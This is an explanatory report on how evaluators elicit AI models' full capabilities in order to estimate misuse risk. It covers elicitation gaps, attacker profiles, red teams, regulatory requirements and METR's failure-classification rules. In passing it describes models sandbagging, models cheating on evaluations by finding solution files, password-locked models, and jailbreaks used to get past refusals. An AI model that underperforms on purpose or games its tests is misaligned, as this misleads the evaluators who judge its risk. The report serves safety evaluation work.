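# Eliciting the Capabilities of AI Systems and Estimating Their Potential for Misuse

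## What capability elicitation is and why a low score can mislead

Capability elicitation means getting the best performance an AI system can give on a task. AI companies and government institutes do this when they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They need to because a language model's performance depends heavily on how people use it. A model that fails a task when given one plain question may pass when it can run code, check its own output and try again. A test meant to show what a determined wrongdoer could do with the model has to get about as much out of it as the wrongdoer would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, accordingly defines eliciting as finding the score that someone could probably reach by improving the finished model about as much as a motivated bad actor would.

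### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. A model that could write a working attack on a piece of software, but declines whenever a user asks, has the capability but not the propensity. The distinction isn't sharp. Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, likens capabilities to skills but concedes that it has no precise way to separate them from propensities. A model that gives thin answers about chemistry gets the same score whether it lacks the knowledge, training has left it reluctant to answer, or it is underperforming on purpose (which researchers call sandbagging).

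Misuse assessments focus on capability because in misuse a human supplies the intention. The model's default behavior matters little when someone is working hard to make it do something else. Developers add safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, to stop a released model from giving harmful help. But a person who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove many of these safeguards with a little further training. For that reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing models with no safeguards suppressing their capabilities. Separate tests are needed to measure whether the safeguards would hold against an ordinary customer.

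The danger from AI systems that act on their own also depends heavily on their propensities, and such a system might use abilities that no human tester found. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) draw this contrast with misuse and conclude that misuse is easier to evaluate, because evaluators need to consider only what people can get the model to do.

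### The means of elicitation

Most elicitation methods are things that skilled users already do. Prompting takes the least effort. The evaluator words the request so that the model plans, splits the task into parts or reasons before it answers. Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or web access let the model act and see the results. A scaffold is the program around the model that lets it use those tools, keep notes and work in many steps. Some scaffolds run several copies of the model that criticise one another's work. With repeated attempts, the evaluator runs the same task many times and keeps the best answer, which is realistic only if an attacker could also tell which answer was best. More computation lets the model reason at greater length or work for longer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples or tasks, and it is the only one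 of these methods that changes the model itself.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Elicitation methods are not interchangeable, though. Evaluators often rely on prompting, but *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) points out that prompting alone does not reliably bring out a model's best performance, even when the model has the capability.

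### What the evaluator measures and what the attacker can reach

A little notation helps here, though it is not standard in the field. Suppose a model attempts a set of tasks, and write *s*(*m*) for the share it solves when someone uses method *m*. A "method" is a complete way of using the model, with its prompt, tools, scaffold, number of attempts, computing budget and any further training. Let *E* be the set of methods that the evaluator tried. Let *A* be the set of methods open to the threat actor, the kind of person or group whose misuse the evaluator wants to assess. Then:

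- measured score = the highest *s*(*m*) for any *m* in *E*
- reachable score = the highest *s*(*m*) for any *m* in *A*
- elicitation gap = reachable score − measured score

Misuse potential depends on the reachable score, but evaluators have only the measured score. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that leaves the measured score below the reachable one. This could not happen if *E* contained everything in *A*. The measured score might then be too high, because the evaluator may have used something the attacker lacks, such as a developer's private fine-tuning access. But nobody can list everything in *A* to check that *E* includes it.

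A success therefore proves much more than a failure. If the model completes a task with even one method, and does so fairly (no leaked answers, no fault in the scoring), then it has the capability, however many other methods fail. For misuse, the remaining question is whether the attacker could use that method too. A failure shows only that the methods in *E* did not work, and a method outside *E* might still work. Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has elicited the best performance.

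Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Its evaluators try several prompts and a simple scaffold, and their best result is 20%. An attacker with a better scaffold and more patience could get 45% from the same model. The elicitation gap is therefore 25 percentage points, and the model is already 5 points past the threshold at which the developer meant to act. Repeating the evaluators' tests would measure the 20% more precisely but would not reveal the gap, because the error comes from their choice of methods. If they had found the attacker's scaffold, one set of runs at 45% would have been enough to show that the model had passed the threshold.

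Real gaps have been larger. Barnett and Thiergart describe one from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime, a separate effort, then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The case is old and the first test elicited very little, so it shows how far a bare test can fall short but is weaker evidence about careful tests of recent models. Barnett and Thiergart think that later models, trained to work as agents, may rely less on scaffolds and be easier to elicit, though they call this prediction very uncertain.

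Redwood Research is fairly hopeful that a failure to elicit a capability is informative when the danger is human misuse. An evaluator can have a red team, a group of people who play the attacker, try to elicit the capability. If the team is plainly more capable than the real attackers, its best result should be at least as high as theirs. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably have more skill. In the notation above, the evaluator argues that *E* reaches at least as high as *A* without listing *A*. The argument holds only while conditions stay fixed, since attackers can pick up methods published after the test.

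Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this in principle, but think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important routes to harm or elicit too little of a model's capability. The two sides differ over how good evaluators are compared with attackers, and the answer depends a good deal on the attackers in question.

### Why elicitation is hard

Evaluators can always try another prompt, another tool or another round of training, and there is no agreed rule for when to stop. One cautious rule would be to put in more effort, weighted for its quality, than the threat actor probably would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers this rule and judges it likely too conservative, a poor use of effort that could go into other safety work. It leaves the right amount of effort as an open question. This is hard to reconcile with Barnett and Thiergart's view that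 an assessment of misuse works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. A developer that puts in less effort than the attacker would may be making a sensible choice about money and staff, but it then has to allow for the gap in some other way.

Near misses are also hard to interpret. Language models can learn a skill from material in the prompt, without further training. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might therefore complete the whole task once a user supplies the right documents, so these failures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

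The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly across models and tasks. A prompt that helps one model may do nothing for another. In response, the institute has written a checklist for its own researchers, which includes setting a proper baseline, running a pilot study, guarding against leaks of test data into training, checking the setup for egregious failures, and reporting negative results so that colleagues do not repeat them. The checklist covers the science fairly well. For the craft, which is the intuitive work of designing prompts and scaffolds, the institute has norms that it expects to change and a working group to maintain them.

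Nobody knows the best score an ordinary model could achieve. An evaluator who raises a score from 20% to 30% has learned that 20% was too low, but cannot tell whether 30% is close to the maximum. Researchers can get around this only by creating models whose full performance they know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* did this by training models to imitate weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Because the password restored full performance, the researchers knew how much capability was hidden and could measure how much of it various kinds of fine-tuning recovered without the password.

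This affects how to read any claim that "the model cannot do X". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about one testing configuration.

### What a wrong score affects

Developers use these scores to decide what protections a model needs. Several have published safety frameworks built on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. If a model is below the threshold, the developer can argue that tests show it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, so it is safe enough without further measures. This report calls this a rule-out argument. The tests mostly use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. For example, no one can ethically check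 whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but an evaluator can ask the model exam questions about how to produce a pathogen. A rule-out argument rests on the model failing such tasks, and under-elicitation can also cause those failures.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One example is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits to having strong safeguards in place before it releases a model at this level. A model reaches "Critical" if it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards while it is still in development.

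This process begins with automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, an internal group of OpenAI leaders may conclude that it has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. The group also weighs other evidence and can ask for deeper study, but the inquiry could end here because of a result like the 20% in the example above.

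OpenAI tries to guard against that by testing the model at its highest settings, with the best scaffolds available, and in a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to comply with requests and hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. Even so, it regards the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was under way.

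On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It cited internal test results and expert judgement, but did not claim to have shown that Astra had the capability. After more evaluations, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards.

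Developers in the European Union no longer decide entirely for themselves how much effort to put into a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI must use elicitation at least as good as the state of the art, keep under-elicitation to a minimum, and match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model.

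## Choosing which attackers the test must match

If evaluators must match the people who might misuse a model, somebody must first decide who those people are. An amateur with a chat account and an intelligence service with a stolen copy of the model will get very different results from the same weights. A score high enough to reflect what the amateur could achieve may be far too low for the intelligence service. Evaluators therefore need a description of the threat actor detailed enough to determine which methods to include in the test.

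### What the attacker brings

The UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes malicious actors by their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, knowledge of the subject and access to computing resources. Technical ability determines whether an attacker can build a scaffold or fine-tune a model, or must rely on what others have published. Subject knowledge helps the attacker ask good questions and judge the answers. A trained microbiologist will notice many errors that could delay an amateur by weeks.

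Money buys computation and can also buy skills the attacker lacks. Time lets the attacker learn from failures and improve the method. The value of repeated attempts depends on whether the attacker can check the results. If each attempt at a task independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A hacker can take advantage of this because he can see whether an attack got into the computer. A novice who asks 20 times for a laboratory procedure gets 20 answers and may not know which one to follow. A hacking test can reasonably count a success if any attempt works, but the same rule in a biology test would overstate what a novice could do.

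### What kind of access the attacker has

With a chat account, an attacker can type requests, read replies and use whatever tools the product includes. A programming interface lets the attacker's own software send the requests, so the attacker can build a scaffold and run many attempts at once. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, which trains a separate version of the model on examples the customer supplies. In all these cases the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can limit requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts.

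Those controls disappear when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model and run it as often as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The attacker's skill also matters less, because a novice who cannot fine-tune a model can download a version that somebody else has fine-tuned.

Someone who steals the weights gets much the same freedom, though they probably share the copy with fewer people. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models, and that this might already have happened. So even a developer that keeps its weights private has to decide whether its test should cover an attacker who has them.

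Developers can also choose their customers. In November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. Vetting makes anonymous amateurs less relevant to the test. Dishonest employees at approved security firms matter more, as do people who take over those firms' accounts, and either may be highly skilled. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of the same programme over the following weeks, which would add possible attackers even though the model stayed the same.

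### Three example attackers

Descriptions of attackers rarely include numbers, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, gives some. Its glossary describes a non-state attacker roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The attacker already has major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the target organisation. The Code uses this description to set standards for protecting model weights, not for elicitation, but the figures are a reasonable starting point for describing a skilled criminal group.

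The table below uses them for that purpose. The other entries are illustrative, and an evaluator would adjust them to the harm in question.

| Attacker | Resources | Access to assume | Elicitation methods to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Basic technical background, little money, weeks of spare time | Chat account or ordinary programming interface | Plain prompts with many follow-up questions; published prompts; ready-made scaffolds and tools; repeated attempts only where a novice could recognise a good answer |
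| Skilled criminal group | About ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million | Programming interface through many accounts; fine-tuning service if the developer offers one | Prompts by subject experts; custom scaffolds; command line and specialist tools; many attempts with a way to check them; long runs; fine-tuning where the service allows it |
| State | Large specialist teams, years, very large computing budget | Stolen weights | Everything above, plus extensive fine-tuning for the dangerous task, scaffolds from a full-time engineering team and the largest computing budget available |

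If the developer publishes the weights, the test for every type of attacker should include fine-tuning. A state is the hardest attacker to imitate faithfully, because an evaluator may not know what a state can do.

### A red team as a stand-in

Redwood Research calls using a red team in place of real attackers "human-bounding elicitation". The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a proxy task for it and uses the red team's best score to estimate the most harm real attackers could cause. The estimate holds only if the red team is at least as capable as those attackers and has at least as good access to the model.

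Redwood Research distinguishes this from "generalization-bounding elicitation", which deals with the possibility that the model itself behaves more dangerously in deployment than in the test. A misuse assessment can need both, because even an excellent red team could get a low score from a model that was deliberately underperforming.

Redwood Research treats the assessment of a red team in a fixed setting as a comparison of labor and skills. The numbers in the EU Code allow a rough version of that comparison. Ten professionals working for three months, or about 60 working days, put in about 600 person-days. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and a team of five would put in 100 person-days over 20 days. Redwood Research's imagined red team of 100 contractors would put in 2,000 over the same period.

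The large team can put in far more labor than the criminal group, and the small team far less. The small team's five evaluators might make up the difference through skill or better access. For example, a helpful-only model saves them the time that criminals would spend getting around refusals. But the developer would have to explain why it thinks these advantages are enough.

The method works best when the model stays on the developer's servers. If somebody publishes a scaffold that makes the model much better at hacking, the red team can repeat the test with that scaffold. If the score has risen too far, the developer can strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. Redwood Research accepts that a red team is less competent than the whole open-source community, but the team only has to remain more capable than the lone attackers who borrow the community's methods. The method also relies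 on the developer repeating the tests soon enough and keeping the weights secure.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can repeat the test but can do little about a bad result. A malicious user can apply the best method published since the release, perhaps years later, to a copy the developer doesn't control. The red team would therefore have to match the research community's future work as well as the attacker's own abilities. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably cannot assemble a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Before release, a developer can fine-tune the model the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but that covers only the methods available at the time.

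### Whether evaluators must beat every attacker

By Barnett and Thiergart's standard, evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. This is demanding because evaluators have to cover every route to harm that a malicious person could exploit, and missing one is enough to make a reassuring result wrong.

Evaluators can gain an advantage from access that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune for a dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage depends on security, because attackers have roughly the same access as evaluators if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. A safety argument that relies on private access therefore also depends on how well the developer protects the weights.

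Redwood Research would agree with much of this, since it also compares evaluators with attackers and loses confidence once the weights are public. But its red team starts with a proxy task chosen in advance. A hundred contractors might be better than any terrorist at getting a model's help with a known pathogen and still provide no evidence about a kind of attack they weren't asked to try. Barnett and Thiergart are right that skill at a given task isn't enough here. Adding contractors helps only if some of them have the freedom and expertise to look for other dangerous uses.

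The number of attackers also matters. If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of finding an important method that the red team missed, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A red team can therefore be better than each group and still miss something that one of them finds. The real chances would not be independent, because people read the same research and try similar ideas. Most people who find a new method will not want to cause harm, but with open weights, a harmless researcher can publish the method and a malicious reader then needs only to follow the instructions.

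A test can still be useful without covering every attacker. Good evidence that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons is valuable even if the test leaves out states, provided the developer claims no more than that. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs who lack resources and expertise. They are much less confident about states, partly because information about the most capable ones is classified.

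They also suggested that states might have little reason to invest in eliciting a model's capabilities if it does not greatly exceed human abilities, since their own specialists could do the work. They made an exception for models that offer new capabilities or make dangerous work much cheaper through automation. That exception now looks important in cybersecurity. According to CNA, OpenAI told customers and the press that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. These are the company's own figures for a product it was launching, but a model that could do even a small part of this would be worth a state's attention. A cybersecurity test that covers only amateurs and criminals would therefore leave out attackers with good reason to use the model.

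The two positions are compatible if developers limit their claims. A strong red team can support a claim about a specific group of attackers and set of tasks, as long as the weights remain secure and the developer keeps the test up to date. A claim that the model adds no misuse risk would have to meet Barnett and Thiergart's standard, and present methods give little reason to think it could.

### What the rules require

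According to the European Commission, the EU Code is voluntary and offers developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

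A signatory must match the misuse actors relevant to each "systemic risk scenario", meaning a way the model might cause large-scale harm. The developer writes these scenarios, so it has considerable influence over which attackers the test covers, but the Code does limit the choice. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for cyberattacks, the European Commission lists two dangers, lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact. Lower barriers mainly concern people who could not previously carry out an attack, while greater impact also concerns people who already could. A test that considered only novices would therefore miss much of the second danger.

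Signatories must also test the model in the way they expect people to use it. If a company plans to sell the model as a coding agent with a command line, its evaluators need to test it with equivalent tools. This holds even if the attacker in the scenario could not have built the agent, because the company will have supplied it.

The chapter includes requirements for the evaluators' working conditions too:

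- They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and to the model's internal workings where appropriate.
- Their computing budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- They need engineering support to find software faults and refusals that could lower the score.
- Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already accepted as safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

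These requirements apply to the full assessment a signatory must carry out before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, developers can use lighter tests that do not have to meet these requirements. A low score on a lighter test is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". OpenAI adjusts its methods to the access it expects people to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it intends to release the weights. It may need a new assessment if it releases the weights of an existing model or starts to offer fine-tuning, since either change can make the earlier assessment out of date. OpenAI's standard is close to the definition of eliciting in Google DeepMind's 2025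 paper on AGI safety, which also uses a motivated bad actor as the measure.

For biological and chemical weapons, the framework's capability thresholds identify the attacker fairly clearly. OpenAI defines the novices in its "High" threshold as people with a basic relevant technical background. The "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A test with novice participants could therefore suit the "High" threshold but give evaluators little information about the "Critical" one.

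The Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends much less on the attacker's skill, because it concerns what a model can do without human guidance. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September 2026, it described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". In a test for this threshold, the attacker's tools and computing budget matter more than their hacking knowledge.

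OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and a California law on AI transparency. OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, and it still used that framework to classify Astra in September.

The elicitation requirements in the EU Code and the *Preparedness Framework* do not include figures for the attacker's staff, money or time. Two developers could therefore both claim to have matched the relevant attacker, even if one assumed a student working alone and the other a professional team with a million euros.

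## Preparing the model: refusals, tools, scaffolds and faults

Once evaluators have decided which attacker to consider, they have to get the model working about as well as that attacker could. Many runs at this stage fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. For example, the model may refuse the task, or a bug may cut off the end of its instructions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines in March 2024 for finding such problems and deciding how to count the failures that remain.

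METR wrote the guidelines mainly for tests of autonomy, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, but meant them to work for other capabilities too. METR wanted the score to reflect what somebody could get from the model with moderate further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all that work. The evaluator does basic elicitation, looks at why the model still fails, and treats each failure according to how easy it would be to fix.

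Evaluators prepare the model partly to match what an attacker could do with it. METR also worries that a developer might alter a model so that it fails the particular tasks in a test but keeps most of the underlying ability. That is harder to get away with if the evaluator tries to improve the model's performance before scoring it.

### Getting past refusals

A refusal does not show that a model lacks a capability, so METR treats ethical refusals as a fault in the setup that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove. The simplest remedy is a helpful-only model, but usually only the developer can supply one.

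An evaluator who reaches a helpful-only model through the developer's ordinary service may still be blocked by classifiers, which are separate filters that stop dangerous requests or replies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has an arrangement with developers that lets it switch these filters off for its hacking tests. An evaluator without such an arrangement can try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, but if the test then fails, the cause could be either that the model lacks the capability or that the jailbreak didn't work.

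Refusals can also be hard to spot. A model may say that it cannot browse the web when it has a working browser, or do half the task and suggest that someone else finish it. METR groups both with ethical refusals. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss the half-finished task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and recommends looking for them in the records of each run. The guide, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their institutes, also tells evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off, which jailbreaks they tried and what effect those had.

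Outside evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for much of this. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI might not get new models from either company to test, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. An institute that can use only the released product has to get past the product's safeguards, so low scores are weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability.

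### Tools, long tasks and the best version

METR expects the evaluator to train the model at least a little in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, if earlier training has not already done this. At a minimum, the scaffold should let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the output, and keep track of a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context length). On a long task the record of past actions exceeds this limit, so the scaffold has to summarise the record, store parts of it elsewhere or drop some of it. METR published some basic agents but expected AI companies to have much better ones, with more capable web browsers and better ways to manage context.

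A new model should not be noticeably worse than older ones at basic tasks such as following instructions and formatting its commands correctly. If it is, the preparation is probably at fault. When the evaluator has several versions of the model or scaffold, the score should come from the best of them. The evaluator can either run them all or explain why the chosen ones are likely to do best.

The service that runs the model can also limit its performance. Companies that host the same model may allow different context lengths, or store its weights at lower precision to save money. The International Network advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and compare the results with scores that the developer or others have published. Evaluators should investigate a large difference before running the full test.

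### Separate tasks for improving and for scoring

The evaluator improves the setup on a development set of tasks and then measures the result on a test set that played no part in the improvements. Without this separation, the evaluator can mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% with each prompt. The measured scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations too high, at roughly 53%. The evaluator would then report a 13-point gain from a prompt that is no better than the others and would score about 40% on new tasks.

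The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the tasks three ways and refers readers to AISI's protocol for details. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five tasks, tune the setup on about 70–80% of the full set, and save the other 20–30% for a single final measurement. These percentages are a rule of thumb and work badly for small collections. With 50 tasks, 20% is only ten tasks, so each one moves the final score by ten percentage points.

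AISI's 2025 checklist also covers parts of the experiment other than this split. Researchers following it establish a baseline, which is the score before they apply the method they are studying. If a new scaffold reaches 35%, the baseline shows whether it raised the score from 10% or only from 33%. Researchers also choose the type of analysis in advance and run a pilot study. A pilot on a handful of tasks can reveal a broken tool before anyone pays for hundreds of runs.

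The checklist also covers data leakage, in which material from the test set gets into the development work. This can happen even if no one trains on the answers, such as when a researcher reads the failed test runs, rewrites the prompt and scores the same tasks again. AISI also tells its researchers to allow for differences between the development and test tasks. A scaffold tuned on short puzzles may not help with a long attack on a network, even if every task in the test set is new.

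### Sorting the failures

METR divides the remaining failures into three types. Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Real failures have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks.

| Type | Examples from METR | What the evaluator does |
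|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; the model waits for approval that nobody will give; it hands in an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left; the scoring program is wrong | Fix the fault and rerun, repair the run and continue from that point, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea; it cannot make use of something it read earlier; it lacks expert knowledge | Try to fix it on the development set, then leave it standing on the test set |
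| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget; its browser cannot read one unusual website; it uses one tool too often | Treat it as spurious, or fix it as far as is reasonable on the development set and leave what remains |

Bugs always count as spurious failures. The model's own bad habits are harder to classify, and METR offers some tests for whether they are spurious too. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to see and correct the mistake, and it should recur, mostly in one direction. For example, a line in the prompt might correct a model that always expects tasks to be easier than they are. If the model sometimes underestimates their difficulty and sometimes overestimates it, its judgement is poor, and METR would call that a real failure.

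Similarly, a failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if the evaluator can fix it by adding the same note to every task's prompt, but real if each task would need its own hint. For example, the note could give today's date or explain how the model's tools work.

The categories fit misuse less well than they fit general autonomy. METR treats tradeoffs leniently because a fix for one task may harm performance on the rest, and a test of general ability should reflect that. But a criminal who wants to break into one kind of system can add the extra logic for the unusual website and ignore the damage elsewhere. So the evaluator has good reason to treat tradeoffs as spurious failures when the attacker has the skill to make such repairs. Leaving them as failures is more defensible when the attacker is a novice who relies on ready-made tools.

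### When to stop, and what to check

Work on the development set goes in rounds. In each round, the evaluator finds the most important causes of failure, fixes or patches over the spurious ones, tries to remove the others through training or engineering, and runs the tasks again. The work can end when the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or when they have dealt with the five largest causes and found that new ones appear as the old ones go. In either case, the evaluator must fix or patch over all spurious failures on the development set.

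METR does not say why it chose five. An outsider can at least check a fixed number, unlike "best effort". But five causes might account for nearly all the failures in one test and less than half in another, so following the rule does not guarantee that little room for improvement remains.

On the test set, the evaluator deals with any spurious failures and leaves most others alone. Someone then reads every run that scored below the maximum and records why. A third party can use these notes and the transcripts to check that each failure was real or a tradeoff. They can also check that the evaluator tried to fix the problem on the development set if it was one of the main causes of failure there.

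METR also lists patterns in the results that suggest something has gone wrong:

- The model fails many easy tasks. Success should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest, so this points to poor elicitation.
- It sometimes succeeds on very hard tasks, which may mean that a lucky guess is enough.
- Scores on one task vary wildly. METR's example is a ten-point task on which the agent gets 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8. The instructions may be ambiguous, or the software may crash on some runs.
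- The model does much better on the development set than on the test set, so the evaluator may have tuned the setup too closely to the development tasks.
- The total score falls after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs. Repairing faults should not make a model look weaker, and METR regards a significant drop as evidence that someone has gamed the test.

METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether its score is reasonable. It suggests trying a password-locked model too, because a good procedure should produce the same score whether or not the lock is on.

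At the end, the evaluators write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough for later improvements. METR does not expect them to rule out the possibility that another team, trying a hundred strategies, might find one that produces a large gain within a week. In its companion protocol for testing autonomous systems, METR asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score, so the declaration does not cover an attacker who gets lucky with an unpredictable method. METR suggests checking the declarations afterwards by letting another team try to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what people later achieve.

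All this preparation takes a fair amount of work, but far less than training a leading model. METR designed the companion protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

### How the count changes the score

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs on the test set. The evaluator reads the other 70 and finds 25 spurious failures, 15 tradeoffs and 30 real failures. If all 70 count as failures, the score is 30%.

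METR lets the evaluator count the 25 spurious failures as successes, which gives a score of 55%. The evaluator may also count the 15 tradeoffs as successes, which raises the score to 70%, although the model's behavior is the same throughout.

Fixing the faults and rerunning gives lower figures, because a run that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next. Of the 75 runs without a spurious failure, 30 succeeded, or 40%. If the evaluator repairs only the spurious failures and those 25 runs succeed at the same rate, they add 10 successes and the score is 40%. If the evaluator repairs the tradeoffs as well, the score might rise to 50%, because 30 of the 60 runs with neither problem succeeded and the 40 repaired runs might add 20 more.

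| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave every failure standing | 30% |
| Fix and rerun spurious failures, leave tradeoffs | about 40% |
| Fix and rerun both | about 50% |
| Count spurious failures as successes, leave tradeoffs | 55% |
| Count both as successes | 70% |

The two rerun figures assume that faults are equally common on easy and hard tasks. Refusals may be more common on the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. If so, the repaired runs would score lower than these figures. Rerunning is still the better choice when the evaluator has the resources, because it measures what would otherwise be a guess. Counting failures as successes is quick and cautious, so it is most useful when the resulting score is still below the threshold.

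Sampling error has a smaller effect. With 100 independent runs and a score of 55%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points in each direction, while the treatment of failures moves the score by up to 40. METR wants evaluators who claim that a model is below a threshold to keep running tasks until the whole interval is below it, with a correction for stopping early. This rule is sensible for chance variation, but if the threshold is 60%, the result in this example depends mainly on how the evaluators treat the tradeoffs. A published score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators also report the number of failures of each type and how they handled them.

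Successes can be spurious too. A bug may give full marks for a wrong answer, or the model may have memorised the solution. Models also cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Removing such successes is right in principle, but it gives a developer an easy way to lower an unwelcome score. METR therefore lets evaluators change and rerun a task on these grounds only if there is a clear bug or if a new trial with people shows that the task has become much easier. It asks for specific evidence of memorisation before they drop a task, and a surprisingly high score is not enough.

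### How much evidence supports the scheme

When METR published the guidelines, it had not used them in a full evaluation or shown by experiment that the types of failure form natural groups or respond to further work as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Other experiments support parts of the procedure. Experiments on password-locked models in 2024 showed that fine-tuning can recover hidden capability, which gives some support to METR's claim that a little training removes refusals and similar habits. METR's own experiment on GPT-4, released with the guidelines, gave rough estimates of how much extra elicitation can improve performance. Neither result shows that two evaluators would classify the same failures in the same way, or that failures labelled "real" would still be classified that way after another month of work.

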